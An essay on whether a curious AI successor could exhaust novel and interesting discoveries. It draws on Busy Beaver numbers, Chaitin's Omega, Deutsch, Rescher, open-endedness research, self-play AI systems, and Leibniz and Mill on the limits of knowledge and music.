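In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined a sequence of numbers based on Turing's theorem. A Turing machine, the imaginary computer from Turing's 1936 paper, moves along an endless tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and is always in one of N states. For each state and symbol, a fixed table determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, or whether it halts. BB(N), the Busy Beaver number for N, is the largest number of steps taken by any N-state machine that starts on a tape of zeros and eventually halts.

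Of the 6,561 possible machines with two states, all that halt do so within 6 steps. The first four Busy Beaver numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

Someone who knew BB(N) could tell whether any N-state machine would halt by running it for that many steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt. No program can decide this for every machine, so no program can compute BB(N) for every N. A computable upper bound would work as well as the exact number, so the sequence must also outgrow every function that a program can compute.

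There are almost 17 trillion machines with five states. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody proved until 2024 that no five-state machine runs longer before halting. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge used symmetries and other shortcuts to reduce the list to about 181 million machines. Its members then wrote programs that recognised common reasons for never halting, such as falling into a repeating cycle. A few machines needed individual proofs. One of them eventually repeats a cycle of more than 8 billion steps, but only after running for more than 10^51 steps. A contributor known only as mxdys wrote out the whole proof in a form that a computer could check.

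The sixth number is far larger. Let T(k) be a tower of k twos, so that T(3) = 2^(2^2) = 16 and T(4) = 2^16 = 65,536. In 2025 mxdys showed that BB(6) is greater than T(T(65,536)), a tower whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Nobody had an upper limit. One obstacle was a machine nicknamed Antihydra. Its behavior depends on the sequence 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on, in which each number is 3/2 times the previous one, rounded down. The machine halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This almost certainly never happens, since odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, but in 2025 nobody knew how to prove it.

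Further along the sequence, the standard axioms of mathematics are no longer enough to determine the values. In 2023 Johannes Riebel described a 748-state machine that runs forever if those axioms are consistent, although the axioms cannot prove that it does. They therefore cannot settle the value of BB(748).

*Complex Novelty* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses these numbers to argue that minds might never run out of deep things to learn. At the time, the fifth number was only conjectured, and the best lower bound for the sixth was about 2.5 × 10^2879. Yudkowsky suggested that because the sequence outgrows any compact description, each new record machine seems to behave in a new and interesting way. An observer with unlimited time would eventually see every record machine halt, but could never be certain that it held the record. Yudkowsky thought this came close to an infinite series of deep insights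 that one could learn but not derive from the earlier ones or from any summary.

Yudkowsky called arguments from Gödel dangerous tools in debate, and thought they offered only inconclusive support, by loose analogy, for the idea that insight is inexhaustible. He also thought the series would take unimaginably long to work through, and that doing so would be impossible unless reality works as it does in Greg Egan's science fiction. And he granted that someone might not find it exciting to study slightly larger Turing machines until the end of time.

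The proof of the fifth number partly supports him. It required new ideas, but a handful of general methods dealt with almost all of the 181 million machines, and researchers learned something specific to an individual machine in only a few cases. Moving up to six states has brought new difficulties, as he would have predicted. But we know only a few values, and many of the new difficulties could fall into the same few kinds.

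### What a finite agent could prove

Suppose an agent writes its mathematics in an alphabet of 16 symbols. It could fill a line of 100 symbols in 16^100, or about 2.6 × 10^120, ways. That is roughly twice the number of bits that Krauss and Starkman estimate a civilisation could ever erase. Almost all of these lines are gibberish, but if only one in a trillion trillion were a sensible question, there would still be more than 10^96 one-line questions.

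A finite memory can hold only finitely many statements, so an agent with unlimited energy might eventually settle every question it could write down. But in a universe like ours, its energy would run out long before then.

An agent with unlimited time could also find every proof without having any ideas, by trying all possible texts in order of length. A finite agent that had to erase just one bit for each text would run out of energy before it had tried every text of 100 symbols. Most interesting proofs are longer than that, so it would need ideas to find them.

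Even brilliant thinking will not always be enough to prove a theorem, because some short theorems have only very long proofs. For any rule a program could use to calculate a maximum proof length from a theorem's length, some theorems have only longer proofs. Otherwise, a computer could tell whether any statement of arithmetic was a theorem by checking every text up to the maximum length, and Church and Turing showed that no program can do this.

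One example is the statement "This statement has no proof in the system with fewer than 10^200 symbols." If it had a proof that short, the system could verify the proof and thereby show that the statement was false, so in a consistent system no such proof exists and the statement is true. The system can also prove the statement by checking that no text with fewer than 10^200 symbols is a proof of it. But any proof must have at least 10^200 symbols, and everything within the cosmological horizon could store only about 4 × 10^122 bits.

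Yet the argument that the statement is true took only a few sentences. It was short because it relied on the assumption that the system is consistent, which the system itself cannot prove. Adding that assumption as an axiom allows a short proof. Gödel pointed out in 1936 that stronger systems can shorten proofs enormously, so an agent has reason to look for new axioms even when its old ones could prove the same statements in principle. But each stronger system also has statements whose shortest proofs are impossibly long.

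New axioms would not remove every limit. A program with enough time and memory can settle every question in one simple logical language about whole numbers and finite sets of them. But in 2002 Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that a circuit able to settle every such question up to 610 symbols long would need at least 10^125 logic gates. Even if each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit would not fit in the observable universe.

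A civilisation that cares about mathematics in general will therefore run out of energy while there are still questions it could have answered with more.

### Truths without a pattern

The unanswered questions might not be worth much, however. The best reason to worry about this comes from Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician who worked at IBM. Suppose that a computer gets its program from coin tosses, one bit at a time, until the program is complete. In the 1970s Chaitin defined a number, Ω, as the probability that such a program eventually halts. A particular program k bits long comes up with probability 2^(−k), so

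Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over every program p that halts and |p| is its length in bits.

The first n binary digits of Ω contain the answer to every halting question about programs of up to n bits. To extract the answers:

1. Run all programs side by side, and each time one halts, add its 2^(−|p|) to a running total.
2. Wait until the total reaches the number formed by the first n digits of Ω. What is left of Ω is then less than 2^(−n).
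3. Any program of up to n bits that later halted would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Ω, which is impossible. So every such program that is still running will run forever.

But nobody can calculate the digits in general, and they have no pattern. A program that prints the first n of them must be at least n bits long, minus a fixed constant, just as almost no long record of coin tosses has a much shorter description. A formal system whose axioms take up n bits can establish at most n digits, plus a fixed constant. To establish a thousand more, mathematicians would have to add about a thousand bits of new axioms, putting in about as much information as they got out.

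This is a problem for Yudkowsky's series of insights. He wanted insights that do not reduce to earlier ones, and the digits of Ω fit that description, but so do the results of coin tosses. The Busy Beaver numbers contain the same information as Ω, since anyone who knew all of them could calculate every digit of Ω, and anyone who knew every digit of Ω could calculate all of them.

Chaitin's result that Ω has no structure doesn't imply that most mathematics lacks structure. Many theorems, including Chaitin's own, have plenty. An infinite supply of irreducible truths is not enough for endless discovery, because the supply could consist of noise. The agent also needs an endless supply of patterns it has not seen before, and none of these results guarantees one.

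### The supply of problems in 2026

If good problems were scarce, one might expect mathematicians to notice when solving them suddenly became much faster, as it did in 2026 because of AI. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the papers form 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reported that each of the 372 results solves an open problem or makes substantial progress on one, and that a single AI agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

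The model made progress on about one problem in eleven. If later models made progress on the same share of the remaining problems every three months, they would have made progress on half the list in under two years. The remaining problems may be harder, but the models will be better too. A list of 4,000 existing problems would not occupy a superintelligent agent for long. Its long-term supply of problems depends on how many good new questions each solution raises, and OpenAI counted only solutions.

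The Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November. It concerns how closely the prime numbers match their expected distribution. For example, it implies that a standard formula for the number of primes below 10^100 is off by less than 10^51, although there are more than 10^97 such primes. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, recalls being asked at a dinner on November 19 whether AI would need several more years to prove it. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and woke the next morning to news of a proof.

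Levent Alpöge, who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, found the proof with Claude, a model made by his employer, the AI company Anthropic. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. That is probably more Lean code than humans had ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The volunteers who maintain Lean's main library certified the proof within a day. They confirmed that the code compiles and proves the right statement, and ran several independent programs to check the logic, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

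*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that the proof also confirmed hundreds of results that mathematicians had shown would hold if the hypothesis were true. But it left people wondering why the hypothesis is true. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so someone who read twenty pages a day would need 34 years to finish. It adds that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. That work would also be discovery, in the sense of finding a much shorter description of something already known.

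A shorter proof may exist, though nobody has a sound one yet. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several people using AI models had found problems in it.

Mathematicians seem more worried about their own future than about running out of problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes a warning that there will be no more mathematics in 50 years "if we don't adapt", but the article is about human mathematicians. In it, Aaronson doubts that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem. According to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026), Ben Green of Oxford sees the potential for a golden age but thinks much of what mathematicians value is under threat.

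Those who discuss the supply of mathematics directly expect it to grow. Etingof and Gerovitch (*Mathematics of the Future*, 2026) think AI will soon uncover a lot of highly interesting mathematics. They expect people to go on choosing the questions even if AI does most of the proving, though they allow that AI may eventually become better at that too. Tao (*Math 2.0*, 2026) says that most frontier problems remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation. He adds that there are infinitely many problems of unlimited difficulty, and concludes that the frontier will always expand.

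That mathematics is infinite and difficult is not enough to support that conclusion, since finding the digits of Ω is also an endless task of unlimited difficulty. Tao's observation about the present frontier is better evidence that good problems are not yet scarce. But it covers only the first months of powerful AI mathematics, and the models involved may be far weaker than a superintelligent agent.

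Yates comes closest to worrying about scarcity. He compares the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to waking to find that a mountain outside the window has vanished, and fears that other landmarks could soon follow. Problems that important may be harder to replace than ordinary ones. The hypothesis was open for 167 years, and part of its importance came from the hundreds of results people built on it in that time. An agent that solved most problems within hours of posing them would rarely leave one open long enough to become so important.

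## Whether new problems can be created without end

A civilisation that had solved every problem it knew of could still create new ones. Mathematicians who settle one question usually pose others, and engineers, artists and game designers work on problems that did not exist until someone invented them. The best-known argument that this can go on forever is David Deutsch's, in *The Beginning of Infinity*.

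### Deutsch's argument

1. People create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising and testing their guesses.
2. Every explanation contains errors, so none is final.
3. Every solution raises new and better problems.
4. Any problem can be solved with the right knowledge, unless a law of nature forbids the solution.
5. So progress has no natural end.

The first premise matters because an agent that can guess at new explanations isn't confined to its current list of hypotheses.

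Deutsch's second premise is well supported if he means that any explanation might contain an error, but it doesn't follow that every explanation does. Someone who has worked through all 5,478 positions of noughts and crosses could have made a mistake, but if they didn't, they could check their work forever without finding one. The same would be true of an agent checking a correct final theory.

Errors might also become too small to matter, though small errors can lead to large discoveries. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was slowly turning in a way Newton's theory could not fully explain. The discrepancy, by modern measurements, is 43 seconds of arc per century, about the width of a small coin seen from 100 metres away. Explaining it took Einstein's new theory of space, time and gravity.

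The third premise generalises from a short history. By Horgan's account of the book, Deutsch thinks knowledge barely grew for most of the human past, apart from brief exceptions such as ancient Athens, until the Enlightenment made criticism respectable. The physicist Michael Berry, in his 2011 review of the book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, reports Deutsch's view that the potential for unlimited creativity has arisen only once. If so, the evidence that solutions keep raising better problems comes mainly from one civilisation over a few centuries.

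Deutsch has an argument for the fourth premise. In a passage quoted in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a reader's notes on the book, he holds that any physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. If no law ruled out some change, yet no amount of knowledge could bring it about, that failure would itself be a regularity of nature. Whatever explained the regularity would then be a law forbidding the change after all.

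Deutsch told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that nothing except the laws of physics stands permanently in the way of creating knowledge. But if dark energy is constant and Krauss and Starkman are right about how little energy a civilisation could collect, those laws mean that no civilisation could keep creating knowledge forever. Deutsch could answer that our present physics, like every other explanation, contains errors. It probably does, but correcting them might show that a civilisation could collect even less energy.

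### Horgan's objections

Horgan liked the book, but he compared Deutsch's optimism to that of someone on a mountaintop, far from the troubles of the people below. He gave his main objections in the Scientific American article *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond the human brain, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The physicist David Deutsch regards this as a step back towards belief in the supernatural. The science writer John Horgan replies that Rees's view is the more scientific one, because natural selection shaped our brains for reproduction and not for understanding black holes.

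Deutsch's answer relies on the fact that any ordinary computer can run any program, given enough memory and time. He thinks human minds are universal in a similar way. Extra memory would therefore help us understand anything we found too long or complicated, but it would not help a chimpanzee understand quantum theory, because a chimpanzee's mind is not universal. If Deutsch is right, a superintelligent agent has even less reason to worry about Rees's suggestion than we do. But a finite agent's memory is always limited, and some explanations may be too long for anything within the cosmological horizon to store.

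Horgan also doubts that scientific progress makes the world easier to understand. Quantum theory predicts experiments superbly, but he thinks it has made reality less comprehensible, and that string theory has made it even less so. He expects further progress to bewilder us more and more. Deutsch says quantum theory makes perfect sense if one accepts the many-worlds interpretation, on which everything the theory allows to happen does happen in some universe. Horgan asks whether an explanation that so few other physicists find compelling is really an explanation. Another review, Physics Today's *The Beginning of Infinity*, also criticizes Deutsch, saying he is unfair to the alternatives.

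Some of this bewilderment comes from human intuitions about solid objects, which a different mind might not share. But Deutsch's argument doesn't exclude a possibility raised by Horgan's prediction, that puzzles could multiply while answers ran out. An agent would then be exhausted even though questions remained, because it could not answer any of them.

### No last problem and no endless series

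Deutsch's conclusion could mean that problems will never run out, or that someone will go on solving them forever. The first could be true without the second, just as there is no largest whole number but anyone counting aloud will eventually stop. The argument supports at most the first claim, so it bears on whether problems could be exhausted but not on whether the solver could run down.

Finite memory is a problem even for the first claim. It can hold only finitely many different explanations, so a series of improvements that never returns to a rejected explanation must end. With any sizeable memory, though, the agent would run out of energy first, as would an agent trying to settle every mathematical question it could write down.

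### Answers that raise questions

The idea behind Deutsch's third premise goes back at least to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in section 57 of his *Prolegomena* (1783) that every answer based on experience gives rise to a new question. He was explaining why experience never fully satisfies people and why they look beyond it, to God and the soul. Kant thought discoveries in mathematics and natural science could continue without end, but he believed philosophers could complete his own subject, metaphysics, so thoroughly that nobody would have any reason to ask more.

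The philosopher Nicholas Rescher worked out how answers produce new questions. He credits the idea to Kant (*A paradox of cognition*, 2014). Every question takes something for granted. For example, one can sensibly ask whether Smith has stopped beating his wife only after learning that he has a wife and used to beat her (an example Rescher borrows from the philosopher R. G. Collingwood in *Question Dynamics*). Science works in the same way. As Rescher points out in *The Reach of Ignorance* (2009), Julius Caesar could not have known that his sword contained tungsten, however intelligent he was, because nobody had the concept of tungsten yet.

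According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, Rescher concluded that science will never end because each answer raises at least one further question that presupposes it. This conclusion depends heavily on the minimum of one new question per answer. Suppose an agent starts with a single question. If every answer raises exactly one more, the agent will never run out. If answers raise 0.9 new questions on average, it can expect to answer only ten in total, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

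Some answers also remove questions. Nineteenth-century physicists wanted to know the density and stiffness of the ether, the substance they thought carried light waves. They never answered those questions, and no longer needed to once they gave up the ether.

Every answer can raise more than one new question if trivial ones count, such as how many letters the answer contained. Rescher's argument requires every answer to lead to a question about as good as the one it settled, and neither he nor Kant proves that this happens.

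He also expected answers to require more and more resources. In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, Rescher (1996) compares research to exploring outwards from the temperatures, pressures and energies that humans are used to. Once scientists have made the major discoveries within reach of one generation of equipment, they need more powerful equipment to make any others. There are also natural barriers, such as absolute zero and the speed of light, and each step towards a barrier is much harder than the last. Rescher sees no absolute limit to discovery, since one can always get a little closer to absolute zero. But any fixed supply of energy is enough for only a limited number of steps.

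Rescher proposed a formula in which knowledge grows only as the logarithm of the available information, so each tenfold increase in information adds the same amount of knowledge. If a civilisation went from 10^20 bits to 10^120, about as many as Krauss and Starkman think it could ever process, it would know only six times as much as before, because 120 is six times 20. The formula can't be exact, since the result depends on the unit of information. If one counts in books of 10 million bits each, the same civilisation ends up knowing almost nine times as much. Even so, the formula shows how discovery could continue for as long as the energy lasted and still add little knowledge.

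In his book on ignorance, Rescher says that we can't measure what we don't know the way we can count the empty squares in a crossword. He infers that nobody can establish that present knowledge will be enough to answer the questions that arise from it. For the same reason, nobody can establish that good questions will keep arising from it.

### New to whom, and learnable by whom

An open-ended process keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, turned this idea into a mathematical definition. A system produces a series of artifacts, which could be theorems, paintings or aircraft designs. The observer tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing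 the first t. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

In other words, there is always something harder to predict further ahead, and seeing more of the series always improves prediction. For an endless textbook in which each chapter builds on all the others, the error in predicting chapter T after reading t chapters might be T − t. A reader who has finished 10 chapters would be wrong by 10 units about chapter 20. After 15 chapters, that error would fall to 5, but the error for chapter 30 would be 15.

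Hughes and colleagues use two televisions to explain why novelty and learnability are both necessary. The first shows static, which stops being novel once a viewer has learned how often each shade of grey appears. The second keeps switching to unrelated channels. It may always be novel, but it isn't learnable, because watching the old channels doesn't help anyone predict the next.

The definition doesn't guarantee that there will always be much to learn, however. Suppose the observer's prediction error is 1/t − 1/T. This rises with T and falls with t, so the system always meets both conditions. Yet after the observer has seen a million artifacts, its error on any later one will be less than a millionth of a unit. The process would still count as open-ended, even though the observer would have almost nothing left to learn.

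Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A machine that designs aircraft might be open-ended for an engineering student. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, and a superintelligent alien might understand them all but find none new. A curious successor would have to surprise itself, which is harder than surprising a human.

Hughes and colleagues also require the observer to choose how to measure errors before it knows anything about the system. Without that rule, an observer could ignore what the system produced, invent its own artifacts, and call any system open-ended.

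### What a fixed memory does to learning

Hughes and colleagues illustrate why memory matters with the example of someone who reads Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty. At first each article makes later ones easier, but eventually the reader's memory fills up and they begin to forget. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. Reading more then no longer guarantees better predictions, and the series of articles stops being learnable.

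One can prove that this must happen in a simple case, where neither the system nor the observer involves chance and the observer has 10 bits of memory. The observer can be in at most 1,024 states, so it can make at most 1,024 different predictions about the 1,026th artifact. But learnability requires the observer's error about that artifact to fall with each of the 1,025 earlier artifacts it sees, which would take 1,025 different predictions. The system therefore can't be open-ended for that observer beyond that point. With n bits of memory, the same argument gives a limit of about 2^n artifacts.

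For any large memory this limit is astronomically large, and ordinary forgetting would become a problem much sooner. The best protection against forgetting is to compress what is known. Hughes and colleagues think human technology has remained open-ended for us because we keep condensing our knowledge into forms that our collective memory can hold. For example, a student who understands the chain rule can forget the examples she learned it from. An artificial mind with a larger memory could keep finding new things it was able to learn after humans no longer could. But its memory would still be finite, and some bodies of knowledge can't be compressed much further.

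### Novelty in a row of cells

Adams and colleagues defined open-endedness without an observer. They started from the fact that a closed system with a fixed rule and finitely many states must eventually repeat itself, and looked for parts of systems that do better. Their two definitions compare a part with an isolated system of the same size:

- Unbounded evolution: the part takes longer to repeat itself than any isolated system of its size could.
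- Innovation: the part goes through a sequence of states that no isolated system of its size could produce under a fixed rule.

A system with six states and two possible rules illustrates the definitions. Under either rule alone, each state always leads to the same next state, so the system must repeat within six steps. If something outside the system switches between the rules, the system might start at state 3, go through 5, 6, 4 and 1, and then keep repeating those four states. Neither rule could produce that sequence alone, so it counts as innovation, but it repeats after four steps, so it isn't unbounded. With different switching, the system goes 3, 5, 6, 6, 4, 1, 2, 5, 6, 4, 1. This sequence counts as innovation because state 6 leads once to itself and later to 4, and it is unbounded because it takes more than six steps to repeat.

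Adams and colleagues experimented with cellular automata, each a ring of cells containing 0 or 1. Each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. They called one small ring the organism and changed its rule at every step in one of three ways. The new rule could depend on the organism's state and rule together with the state of a second ring, the environment. It could also depend on the environment alone or be chosen at random.

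The table gives the percentage of runs that passed both tests. The environment is the same size as the organism in the second column and two and a half times as large in the third.

| Cells in the organism | Own state and equal environment | Own state and larger environment | Environment alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
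| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.7 | 0.00047 |

Success became very rare in larger organisms driven by the environment alone or by chance, and the researchers found no successes with eight cells. Organisms whose rules depended partly on their own state did better, and larger environments made success more common. Adams and colleagues concluded that only this state-dependent method scales. They consider it typical of life, where genes affect a cell's state and that state switches genes on and off.

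The conclusion is weaker than it sounds. "Scales" here means that more successes are possible without changing how the organism updates its rule. An organism driven by the environment alone needed an environment of exactly eight cells, one for each entry in the rule, so enlarging the environment would break that condition. The organisms were also tiny. A seven-cell organism counts as a success if it goes more than 128 steps without repeating, but with an environment of the same size it has at most 2^7 × 2^7 × 256, or about 4.2 million, combinations of states and rules, so it must eventually repeat.

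*The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata* (Adams, 2021) describes a later experiment in which two rings of three cells changed each other's rules. The rings passed both tests when a random choice at every step determined whether they responded to their own state, the other's or both. They never passed when they always responded to both. In the larger organisms of the first study, by contrast, randomness had worked badly. However, Adams followed each run for only 16 steps, and it isn't surprising that frequent random choices prevent exact repetition for that long.

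A closed finite system fails these tests by definition, because it is the standard of comparison. The experiments therefore can't show whether such a system would run out of novelty in any other sense. A civilisation could pass only while something outside it kept disturbing it, and one that had turned everything within its horizon into parts of itself would have nothing left outside it. It might still have more to discover than it could get through before its energy ran out. The tests also don't require anything to be learnable, so part of a system could be producing gibberish even if it never repeated itself.

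### Machines that set their own problems

Researchers have built several systems that invent problems as well as solve them. Hughes and colleagues describe one called POET, which trains a population of simulated agents to cross difficult ground. Each agent has its own terrain, and the program keeps making small changes to the terrains and moving agents between them. Skills learned on one terrain are useful on another, so agents eventually cross ground they could not have mastered by training on it directly. But a fixed set of parameters describes every terrain, so POET can't create new challenges once its agents can cross every terrain those parameters allow.

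Another system, AdA, chooses from 25 billion task variants in a simulated world, favouring those it will learn most from. Its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. A larger neural network and a richer set of tasks both helped, which suggests these limits came from the design.

Language models can draw on a much wider range of problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model write its own programming puzzles and try to solve them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. The model received the highest reward for setting puzzles it solved only occasionally, and none for those it always or never solved. Although it trained on no puzzles written by people, it did better on standard tests of mathematics and coding than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human examples.

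The outside check seems important. *R-Zero* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that set itself mathematical problems but treated its most common answer to each one as correct. As the problems became harder, the proportion of those answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 percent in three rounds.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues built a programming agent that rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, including mediocre ones, and can build on any of them. Over 80 rounds, its score on a test of real software repairs rose from 20 to 50 percent. It did worse when the researchers removed the archive and let it build only on its latest version. This is good evidence that keeping unpromising ideas helps. But people chose the test, and it has a maximum score, so the result doesn't show whether an agent can create new problems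 without end.

AI has become much more capable since then, but the mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 concerned existing problems, so they are not evidence about whether AI can invent new ones.

### Models left to themselves

Other experiments let models talk or create without a task. In 2025 Anthropic connected two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 and let them discuss anything. At least nine in ten conversations soon turned to consciousness and the nature of the models' own existence. By the thirtieth message, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with effusive thanks, phrases in Sanskrit, or blank messages.

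Generated pictures show the same tendency. Arend Hintze and colleagues, in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2025), linked a program that draws pictures from descriptions to another that describes pictures. Each description became the instruction for the next picture. They ran 700 loops for 100 rounds each, starting from many different prompts. The pictures fell into just 12 common groups, such as lighthouses in storms, cities at night and palatial rooms. Adding more randomness to the descriptions did not prevent this.

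A short description leaves out most of what is in a picture, and the drawing program fills the gaps with whatever was common in its training data. Unusual details therefore tend to disappear over many rounds. The two copies of Claude probably settled down for a related reason. Each copy responded to the conversation so far, neither copy's network changed as they talked, and nothing new came in from outside.

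These experiments show that a capable system can produce text or pictures indefinitely with little novelty. Claude Opus 4 was among the strongest models of its time, and its conversations still converged. But the experiments are weak evidence about a curious successor, which could learn from its earlier work, run experiments, and notice when it was repeating itself. Nobody had asked the two copies of Claude to avoid repetition, and the picture programs could not prefer a new image to a familiar one.

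No experiment of limited length could show that novelty will last forever, either. The longest-running known example is life on Earth, which has been producing new forms for more than 3.5 billion years using outside energy, mostly from the Sun. That is about 1/28,000 of the time left before the last ordinary stars burn out.

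## Whether the remaining discoveries would still be interesting

An endless supply of new things may include few that are worth attention. An AI successor could keep proving theorems, composing songs and setting itself puzzles until its energy ran out, but find after a while that hardly any of them were worth the effort. Interestingness is whatever makes a new fact, problem or work worth attention beyond being new. People worried about how much of it there is long before anyone thought of AI successors.

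### Leibniz on running out of things to say

Around 1693 the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz calculated an upper limit on human knowledge. In *De l'horison de la doctrine humaine*, he started from the fact that 24 letters are enough to write down anything people can teach each other. To be generous, he allowed for truths so long that someone who lived for a thousand years would need a whole lifetime to read one. According to Forman, in *Leibniz on Human Finitude, Progress, and Eternal Recurrence*, Leibniz imagined this person reading ten million letters a day, which comes to 3.65 × 10^12 in a lifetime. The number of different texts of that length is

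24^(3.65 × 10^12) ≈ 10^(5 × 10^12).

Leibniz set an upper limit on the number of different texts a human could read, a 1 followed by about 7.3 trillion zeros. Nearly all of these texts are false or meaningless, but they include every truth a human could ever read. So if people lasted long enough and kept talking, they would eventually have nothing new to say.

Leibniz came back to the subject in 1715, in *Apokatastasis panton*, which Forman translated in 2017. Only finitely many theorems fit on a page, so minds that seek the truth forever must either repeat theorems they already know or move on to longer and longer ones, which requires the minds to grow too. He made an exception for what we learn through the senses, because he thought experiences could vary infinitely without taking longer to describe. Modern physics leaves little room for this exception, since a bounded region with bounded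 energy has only finitely many distinguishable states.

Forman points out a gap in the argument. A finite number of texts might express infinitely many truths, because the same letters can mean different things in different languages, and "it is raining" is true on some days and false on others. This doesn't help a mind with finite memory, though, because it can't tell infinitely many meanings apart.

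The limit is real but too far away to matter, because a civilisation would run out of energy long before it ran out of one-line statements. The same is true of one-line questions in mathematics.

Leibniz made a more worrying point in passing when he wrote that every grain of sand could supply many new truths, though not very important ones. A successor could measure the exact shape of every grain on every beach and learn something new each time, but hardly anyone would find those discoveries interesting.

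### Mill's fear for music

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill had a similar worry about music when he was about twenty and depressed. Futility Closet's *A Niente* (2012) reprints the passage from his *Autobiography* (1873). Mill reasoned that the octave's five tones and two semitones combine in only a limited number of ways, few of them beautiful. He feared that composers had already found most of the beautiful ones, leaving no room for a long succession of Mozarts and Webers. Looking back, he compared himself to the philosophers of Laputa in *Gulliver's Travels*, who feared that the sun would burn out.

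Suppose a melody has 16 notes, each with one of seven pitches and one of four lengths. That gives 28 choices for each note, and

28^16 ≈ 1.4 × 10^23

melodies. At ten seconds each, hearing them all would take 4.5 × 10^16 years, about 450 times as long as ordinary stars will last. Mill would have replied that most of them are ugly, and he would have been right. If one in a trillion is beautiful, there are about 140 billion beautiful melodies, enough for 45,000 years of listening. If only one in 10^20 is beautiful, there are about 1,400, and a listener could get through them in four hours.

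The number of possible melodies is therefore little guide to how many beautiful ones there are, because nobody knows what proportion are beautiful. There are more long melodies than short ones, but a smaller proportion of them might be beautiful. Many beautiful melodies would also be near-copies of each other. For any one melody, about 11 million others differ from it in three notes or fewer, and most listeners would probably hear many of these as variations on the same tune.

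Mill also assumed that composers would keep working within the same limits. Verdi, Wagner and jazz were still to come, and they often added new harmonies, rhythms or instruments rather than new arrangements of the same seven notes.

### Peer and the table legs

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) contains a bleak picture of a mind with unlimited time. Peer, a software copy of a human being, has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. He previously studied the human brain for 67 years, then wrote more than three hundred comic operas, then proved new results in group theory. A program he calls his exoself replaces each passion with another at random intervals.

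Yudkowsky, who quotes the passage in *Complex Novelty*, finds it horrifying. Peer is never bored, but carving another table leg teaches him nothing new. Yudkowsky takes the story to imply that after some group theory, a few operas and the mystery of consciousness, little else is worth doing. A commenter disagreed because the exoself chooses Peer's passions at random, so he might have had plenty of better options. That seems right. Peer's life is evidence that an agent able to edit its tastes could be completely absorbed in something worthless, but not that the worthwhile things had run out.

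Yudkowsky answers the fear of running out of fun by first conceding that learning uses it up. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time discovers ideas that apply far beyond it, such as that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest in place, or that parity, an odd-or-even test, proves some arrangements impossible. They learn much less from a second cube, and a larger or even four-dimensional one probably offers nothing as fundamental as parity. Smarter minds generalise faster, so they get bored with any given type of problem sooner.

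Yudkowsky thinks problems are fun only when they are neither trivial nor impossible for the mind working on them. A chimpanzee, for example, can't enjoy a Rubik's Cube at all. As a mind learns, some problems become too easy to be fun, while others that used to be impossible become solvable. Yudkowsky calls the set of worthwhile activities "fun space", and argues that it grows with intelligence faster than a mind can use it up.

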